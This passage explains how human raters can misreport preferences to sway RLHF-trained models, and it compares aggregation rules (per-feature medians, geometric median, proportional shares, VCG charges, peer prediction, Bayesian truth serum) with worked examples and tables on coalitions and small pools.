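As in the earlier analysis of exaggeration, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that an answer's value to a rater is a weighted sum of the answer's d features. The developers estimate each rater's weights from m comparisons made by that rater. The length of each rater's weight vector is at most B. One existing method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, adds up all the raters' estimated weights, allows for estimation errors, and trains the model with the highest total benefit.

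One rater can ruin this method by claiming to care about a feature that matters to nobody. In a version of the paper's example, 1,000 raters each care about accuracy with a weight of 0.01. Another rater cares only about mentions of a favourite hobby, with a weight of 1. Nobody cares about semicolons. B is 10, and the developers have enough comparisons to estimate all the weights exactly.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
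|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0 |
| Mentions of the hobby | 0 | 0.1 |
| Semicolons | 0 | 0.995 |
| Total benefit according to honest reports | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Total benefit according to reports after the lie | 9.9 | 9.95 |

The lying rater claims a weight of 10 on semicolons and none on the hobby, so the trained model gives answer B. That rater gains 0.1, and the other 1,000 raters lose everything the model could have given them.

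The liar can outweigh 1,000 honest raters because each of them has such a weak preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues set each honest rater's weight at B/(n − 1), so their weights always add up to B, the most one rater can have. The total loss therefore stays close to 10 however large the pool is, while the loss per rater falls as 1/n. If each honest rater's weight were fixed at 1, the liar could defeat ten of them but not eleven. So a large pool protects against exaggeration only if no single report can be far stronger than a typical honest one.

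Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, find the same dependence when several parties train a model together, each computing updates from its own data. In their example, the parties estimate an average, and one of them multiplies its updates by a factor a. After long training, the distance between the shared result and that party's ideal shrinks to

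n / (a + n − 1)

of what it would have been. With a at 10, this is 53% in a group of ten and 99.9% in a group of 10,000. But if nothing limits a, a party in the larger group can still halve the distance by setting a to about 10,000.

### The price of exact strategyproofness

A strategyproof method would rule out the semicolon trick, but in the worst case it achieves at most 1/n of the possible benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this by treating training as an election. They take a single prompt and give each candidate answer its own feature, so raters can rank the answers in any order. A rater's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice slightly less, and every other answer almost nothing. A strategyproof training method then amounts to a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such a rule must either always pick one fixed rater's favourite or always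 choose between the same two answers.

Both kinds of rule can choose answers with little total value to the raters. Suppose there are n raters and the rule always follows one of them. If that rater ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last, the rule picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B would have been worth about n. If the rule only chooses between two fixed answers, all the raters may dislike both, and the total benefit is then close to zero.

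Adding chance doesn't help. Gibbard proved in 1978 that a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a mixture of rules that follow one rater and rules limited to two answers. Suppose there are thousands of possible answers, and each of n raters has a different favourite but the same second choice. The rules that follow one rater never pick the second choice, because it is nobody's favourite. The rules limited to two answers can't cover thousands, so there is always an answer they almost never pick, and it may be the shared second choice. Picking that answer would give each rater a benefit of almost 1, or about n in total, but the mixture gives a total of about 1. This is 10% of the possible benefit with ten raters and 0.1% with 1,000.

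This limit gets worse as the pool grows, whereas earlier results showed the gain from misreporting getting smaller. Both can hold because the theorem requires the gain to be exactly zero in every possible situation. In the case with the shared second choice, a simple method could add up the raters' values, each between 0 and 1. The shared second choice would then get almost n points, and each favourite about 1. A rater who lies can lower the winning total by at most one point, so with three or more raters nobody can change the result, which is nearly the best possible. The simple method can be manipulated in other cases, mainly near-ties, which become rarer in large pools. A strategyproof method has to prevent manipulation in those cases too, and it can do so only by ignoring almost all the raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between honest reporting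 and the benefit to the group.

### A median for each feature

The trade-off becomes milder if developers accept that raters can gain a little from misreporting and if the features are independent. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the average feature levels available to the model fill a hyperrectangle, a box with d dimensions, so each feature can take any level between its minimum and maximum regardless of the others.

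Under this assumption, the best model for a given set of weights maximizes every feature with a positive weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the signs matter, so each feature becomes a vote between two options, where honesty is the best strategy. If the developers use the median of the raters' weights, the majority decides the sign for each feature.

For example, five raters might give bluntness the weights −2, −1, −1, −1 and 6. The average is 0.2, so a method based on averages makes the model as blunt as possible. One of the raters with a weight of −1 could reverse this by reporting −3 instead. The median is −1, so a method based on the median makes the model as gentle as possible, and the fifth rater can't change that even by reporting 600.

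In practice, the developers see only comparisons, from which they have to estimate the weights. The algorithm that Kleine Buening and colleagues propose, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, allows for errors in these estimates. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.) It has five steps:

1. Fit each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's comparisons.
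2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the rater's true weights. Its width is proportional to about √(d/m).
3. Pick one set of weights from each region and take the median for every feature. Collect all the medians that such picks can produce.
4. Score each possible model by the lowest benefit that any of these medians gives it.
5. Choose the model with the highest such score.

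If the developers knew the weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. With estimates, a rater who slightly likes bluntness might seem to dislike it, and exaggerating reduces that risk. The gain from misreporting is at most

constant × κ × √((d + ln(n/δ)) / m),

where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. κ is small if the rater's comparisons reveal their weight on every feature that a model could vary. Most guarantees for RLHF only require good data about the best model, but a lie could lead to any model, so this one requires good data about all of them.

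Halving this limit takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater. Adding raters doesn't reduce it, because it has to hold even when the others are evenly split on a feature and one rater decides the result. If the others' reports are random, these ties become rarer as the number of raters grows, so the expected gain from misreporting should shrink too.

The limit is weak at realistic workloads. Raters in MultiPref averaged about 184 judgements each, so with ten features √(d/m) is about 0.23. If every answer's feature vector has length at most 1, the constant includes the factor 2 + exp(B) + exp(−B), which is about 5 when B is 1 and about 150 when B is 5. Even when B is 1, the limit exceeds 1 on a scale of benefits that runs from −1 to 1.

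On the other hand, the lies that remain do little harm. A rater who understands the algorithm may exaggerate a weight but has no reason to reverse its sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their guarantee about the group's benefit still holds if raters exaggerate in this way. Compared with the best model, the loss in average benefit is at most

constant × √(d × ln(n/δ) / n) + constant × n × √((d + ln(n/δ)) / m) × coverage,

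where coverage is small if every rater's comparisons provide good information about the best model.

The first term falls as raters join, but the second grows. Leaving aside constants, logarithms and coverage, the two are equal when m, the number of comparisons per rater, is n³, where n is the number of raters. That means a million comparisons each for 100 raters, and a billion each for 1,000. These figures probably overstate the problem. The factor n appears because the proof replaces the raters' estimates one at a time and adds up the errors. But errors in the estimates can't shift their median by more than the largest single error, so a sharper proof could probably remove much of the growth.

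A more serious problem is that the first term relies on the median approaching the average in large pools. This happens when opinions are spread symmetrically, but not when they are skewed. If 80% of raters give bluntness a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 6, the average is 0.4 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The algorithm then makes the model gentle, although a blunt one would bring more total benefit.

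The box assumption may also fail for language models. Brevity and thoroughness are not independent, because a short answer can't cover every exception. A rater who mainly wants brevity might then gain by pretending to dislike thoroughness. Training with a KL penalty would also restore some of the incentive to exaggerate, because the model would respond to the size of each median as well as its sign.

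### The geometric median

Another way to combine the raters' weights is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each report in effect pulls the result towards itself with the same force, however far away it is, so a single extreme report can't move the result arbitrarily far, as it could with an average. With a single feature, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

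The geometric median isn't strategyproof when there are several features. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) measure a liar's gain as the result's distance from the rater's ideal after an honest report, divided by its distance after the best lie. This ratio is about 1.15 in a simple example with three raters, but they prove that it has no upper limit in the worst case.

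They also prove that in large pools, the ratio very probably stays below a fixed number if the other reports are independent draws from a smooth distribution with at least five features. This number is 1 when opinions vary equally in all directions, and it rises when raters are much more divided on some features than on others. The number doesn't fall towards 1 as the pool grows.

But a ratio can be large even when the gain is tiny. The set of results that one rater can bring about shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a rater whose ideal is far from the result gains almost nothing in relative terms. Only a rater whose ideal is already very close to the result can have a high ratio. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also note that large gains require an ideal in a very precise position.

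Misreporting is a greater concern when every rater is strategic. A rater's best lie is usually to report a position closer to the line along which the other raters are most divided. If all raters do this, their reports become even more one-dimensional, which strengthens the incentive to do it again. Eventually, the result may reflect only the most divisive feature.

Developers could counter this by rescaling the features so that raters pull less strongly along the divisive ones. With the right scaling, the ratio approaches 1 in large pools. However, the right scaling depends on which features the raters care about most, and nobody has a general method for finding it.

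Taking a separate median for each feature protects better against lying, but it can produce a combination that nobody wants. Suppose three raters divide a budget among three topics, and each gives the whole budget to a different one. The median for every topic is zero, so no topic gets any money. The geometric median gives each topic a third.

### Giving each group its share

A model can represent minorities by giving their preferred answers some of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the probability of each answer close to the share of raters who like it best. If 51% prefer A and 49% prefer B, a model trained the standard way without a KL penalty always gives A, and a two-point shift in opinion can reverse the result. A proportional model gives A 51% of the time.

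Answering each query with a random rater's favourite would be strategyproof and would give each answer in exact proportion to the share of raters who like it best. But comparisons of two answers don't fully reveal that share, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on it. If 45% of raters prefer A to B, then at most 45% can have A as their favourite. The limit for each answer is the lowest share of raters who prefer it to any single rival, and the model gives answers in proportion to these limits.

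For example, suppose 45% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, A, C, and 20% rank them C, B, A. The limits are 45% for A, 55% for B and 20% for C. They add up to 120%, so the model gives A 37.5% of the time, B 45.8% and C 16.7%.

A's supporters can do better by falsely ranking B last. B's worst result then falls to 35%, the limits add up to 100%, and A's share rises to 45%. One person can't do this, because B's result against C has to fall from 80% to below 55% before anything changes, which takes more than a quarter of the pool. In general, a group that is a fraction w of the raters can't raise its favourite's share above (1 + w)/2 by lying. For a group of 1%, that worst-case limit is 50.5%, so it does little to rule out large gains by small groups.

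Kim and colleagues tested film recommendations using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard RLHF, a group that lied raised its favourite film's probability by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Under a version of their method that leans slightly towards widely supported films, the average increase was below 0.1 points. But people preferred standard RLHF's recommendations to random ones 77.8% of the time, and preferred the fully proportional method's recommendations to random ones only 59.9% of the time.

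Proportional training also ignores everything below a rater's first choice. If 1,000 raters each have a different favourite answer but share a second choice they like almost as much, a model that follows the favourites exactly gives each rater their favourite once in a thousand times and never produces the second choice.

Like the median, proportional training ignores how much raters care. The table uses the earlier example, in which 70% of raters value A 0.5 units more than B, and 30% value B 4 units more than A.

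| Rule, with honest raters | How often the model gives B | Average benefit compared with always giving A |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average benefit | 100% | 0.85 |
| Pooled RLHF | 56% | 0.48 |
| Proportional shares | 30% | 0.26 |
| Median | 0% | 0 |

### Limits on weight and choice of prompts

Developers can keep an ordinary reward model and limit each rater's influence on it. In the earlier pool, where one rater supplies half the judgements and 1,000 others supply the rest, capping each rater at 1% of the total weight raises the effective number of raters from just under four to about 926. The prolific rater's 1,000 judgements then count as about ten, so the cap effectively discards almost half the data.

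A limit on each rater's weight reduces what a rater can gain by exaggerating, but the same misreport still benefits them most. If all n raters who judge a subject must count equally, the limit also can't reduce anyone's share below 1/n, so each of five cardiologists keeps 20% of the weight.

Assigning prompts at random makes it harder for raters to target a particular question. Suppose 10,000 raters give 100 judgements each, three raters judge each prompt, and the developers keep the majority's choice. A coalition of 100 raters who can choose their prompts can place two members on each of 5,000 prompts and decide them all. If the developers assign prompts at random, the coalition has two or more members on only about 100 of the roughly 333,000 prompts, or about 0.03%.

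This protection covers only individual prompts. A coalition that wants the model to be blunter can favour blunt answers on whatever prompts its members are assigned, and the reward model will combine their judgements. Random assignment across the whole workforce would also send cardiology questions to people who know nothing about the subject. If the developers instead draw three judges from five cardiologists, two who cooperate will both be chosen 30% of the time.

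### Charging raters for their influence

A standard method in economics is to charge people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. This makes honesty the best strategy while still taking into account how strongly people feel. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to groups that share the cost of training one model, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city.

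They show that without charges, a group can almost always gain by lying when training maximises total benefit minus a penalty such as the KL divergence. A group that values every answer, but some more than others, can understate the value of its least favourite. The trained model then gives that answer less often and the group's preferred answers more often, whatever the other groups report.

The remedy extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Each participant pays

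best total for the others without this participant − total for the others under the chosen model,

with the training penalty counted in both totals. Suppose the other raters together value version B of a model at $200 more than version A, and one rater values A at $300 more than B. The developers release A, and this rater pays $200. If A had been worth only $100 more to the rater, claiming $300 would have meant paying $200 for something worth $100. Honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report and however few they are. The charge also removes the gain from overstating a group's size.

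In a large pool, most raters never change which of two versions is chosen, so they pay nothing. But the scheme measures benefit in money, which gives wealthy raters more influence. It also charges people who expect a wage, although developers could deduct the charge from that wage. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe payments as often impractical in real-world applications and propose a method that uses none.

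Chen and Wang point out that VCG schemes often collect more money than they pay out. In their scheme for joint training, the participants pay one another, so the payments cancel out. They prove that a participant's total gain from manipulation stays finite even if training never ends. However, their participants compute updates to a shared model rather than compare answers.

### Rewarding accuracy and agreement

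Developers can also reward good raters with more influence instead of money. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan in which raters give feedback one after another and developers combine it in a weighted average. Over time, the method identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts the weights to encourage honesty. It assumes raters want to influence the estimated rewards, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume raters care about the finished model.

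Weights based on accuracy can become very unequal. If a rule cuts a rater's weight by 10% after each error, then after 100 judgements someone who is wrong 10% of the time has about three times the weight of someone who is wrong 20% of the time. After 1,000 judgements, they have about 38,000 times the weight. A patient rater could build up weight with honest answers and later use it to lie on a question that matters. The method also needs a standard of accuracy, and on questions of taste the only one available may be other raters' answers.

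A bonus for agreeing with the majority gives raters a new reason to lie. Suppose a rater prefers A but believes each of the others has a 70% chance of choosing B. The table shows the rater's chance of earning a bonus for matching the majority of the others.

| Other raters | Chance of a bonus for the honest answer | For the false answer | Gain from lying, as a share of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
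| 1 | 30% | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% | 57% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% | 84% |
| 101 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

When a bonus depends on matching the majority, the motive to misreport grows with the pool, because the majority answer becomes easier to predict. If the bonus depends on matching one randomly chosen rater instead, the gain from misreporting stays at 40% of the bonus in a pool of any size. Each rater's influence on the model shrinks as the pool grows, so in a pool of 10,000, a one-cent bonus may well matter more to a rater than their answer's effect on the model.

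These raters lie for money, not to change the model, so their answers aren't misreports in the sense used so far, but the false judgements still enter the training data. They also all favour the same option, so a true split of 70% to 30% can turn into unanimous support for B. If everyone wrongly expects a majority for B, everyone may report B even though 60% prefer A, and the reports will seem to confirm the mistake.

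### Payments that don't reward conformity

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that compare raters with one another without rewarding simple conformity. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses a version that needs several tasks. The score is how often two participants agree on the same task, minus how often the answers of one match the other's answers to different tasks. Someone who always picks the first answer agrees with others equally often in both cases and scores zero.

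Suppose the first answer is truly better in half of all comparisons, and two raters each recognise the better one 80% of the time. They agree on the same comparison 68% of the time and on different comparisons 50% of the time, so the average score is 0.18. The general formula is

2 × π × (1 − π) × η × η′,

where π is how often the first answer is better. η is how much more often one rater picks the first answer when it is better than when it is worse, and η′ is the same for the other rater. Here both are 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Distorting one's answers lowers η and therefore the score.

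The score becomes more reliable with more judgements. Its typical random error in this example is about 0.22 after 10 comparisons and 0.07 after 100, so only the longer record clearly distinguishes an honest rater from someone who clicks at random. Jiang and colleagues prove that their guarantees also strengthen as the number of tasks grows.

They designed their system for web pages that an AI summarises, not for raters. It scores each page by checking it against claims from the other pages, and leaves out pages with low scores. The method assumes that participants' answers are related only through a common truth, which suits claims that are true or false but may not suit people's tastes. A rater who prefers the opposite of what most others like has an η of −0.6 and an average score of −0.18. Reversing every answer raises that score to 0.18, and this incentive to misreport doesn't shrink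 as the pool of raters grows.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, is better suited to questions of taste. Raters give their own answer and predict how the others will answer. They earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the raters predicted on average. This rewards honesty because people tend to see their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose those who prefer A expect 40% of raters to choose it, and those who prefer B expect only 20% to do so. Someone who prefers A then expects the average prediction for A to be about 28%, so A should turn out to be more common than predicted. Someone who prefers B expects 20% of raters to choose A and the average prediction for A to be 24%, so B should turn out to be more common than predicted.

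Prelec's guarantee requires many participants, so that one rater's answer doesn't noticeably change the shares. With five cardiologists, each answer changes them by 20 percentage points. Raters also have to make a prediction for each question, which takes time. The guarantee also assumes that raters start from the same beliefs when they draw conclusions about others.

A bonus for honest answers can work well in a large pool. Suppose a rater would pay $100 for each point by which the mean rating moves towards their ideal. In a pool of n raters, reporting 0 instead of 3 moves the mean by 3/n points, which is worth 3 cents to this rater when n is 10,000. If honest answers earn just over 3 cents more than false ones, the rater has no reason to lie. Paying this bonus to all 10,000 raters costs a little over $300, and the total is the same for any pool size because the bonus needed falls as 1/n.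 Deterring a campaigner who would pay $100,000 per point raises the total to a little over $300,000.

### Groups, unequal weights and small pools

Several of these rules work against a lone liar but fail when raters cooperate. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that coalitions can manipulate separate medians for each feature. Members can trade votes. Suppose one of three raters gives bluntness a weight of 5 and humour −1, another gives bluntness −1 and humour 5, and the third gives both −1. Honest reports produce a model with neither feature. If the first two each claim to like both features, the model has both, and each one's benefit rises from −4 to 4.

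Charging raters for their influence can fail if just two of them misreport together. Suppose two raters each value A at $50 more than B, and the other raters together value B at $200 more than A. Honest reports lead to B. But if the two raters each claim to value A at $500 more, A wins and neither pays anything, because A would still have won if either one had been left out.

In peer prediction, a group of raters can agree to always pick the longer answer. If length is unrelated to quality and the longer answer comes first half the time, members' choices always match on the same comparison but match only half the time on different ones. Their average score with each other is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.18 for two honest raters. In the example above, colluding pays better than honesty once the group makes up about 26% of a rater's peers, whatever the size of the pool.

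| Rule | Coalitions | Unequal weights | Small pools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic median | Can trade votes between features | Each rater counts once, but all must give many answers | Works if each rater gives many answers |
| Geometric median | No minority gains full control, but groups still have influence | Works if each person counts once | Guarantee needs many raters |
| Weight limits | No protection | Strong protection | Shares can't all fall below 1/n |
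| Random assignment | Prevents targeting of single prompts | Works only with equal workloads | Little protection |
| Proportional shares | Limit depends on the group's share | No protection if prolific raters count for more | One of five raters counts for 20% |
| Charges for influence | Two people can defeat it | Works, because raters pay for their effect | Works |
| Weights based on accuracy | Members can support one another if agreement is the standard | Makes weights more unequal | Few raters to compare with |
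| Bonus for matching the majority | A group that forms the majority sets the standard | No protection | Still rewards lying |
| Peer prediction over several tasks | Fails if the group is large enough | No limit on influence | Works if raters share many tasks |
| Bayesian truth serum | No protection | No limit on influence | Needs many raters |

One person with several accounts can exploit most of these rules without finding any partners. Extra accounts can sway a median, as in the earlier example. They can also get around a weight limit, increase a group's share and agree with one another in peer prediction. Two accounts are enough to avoid the charges for influence. Developers therefore have to verify that each account belongs to a different person before relying on any of the guarantees.
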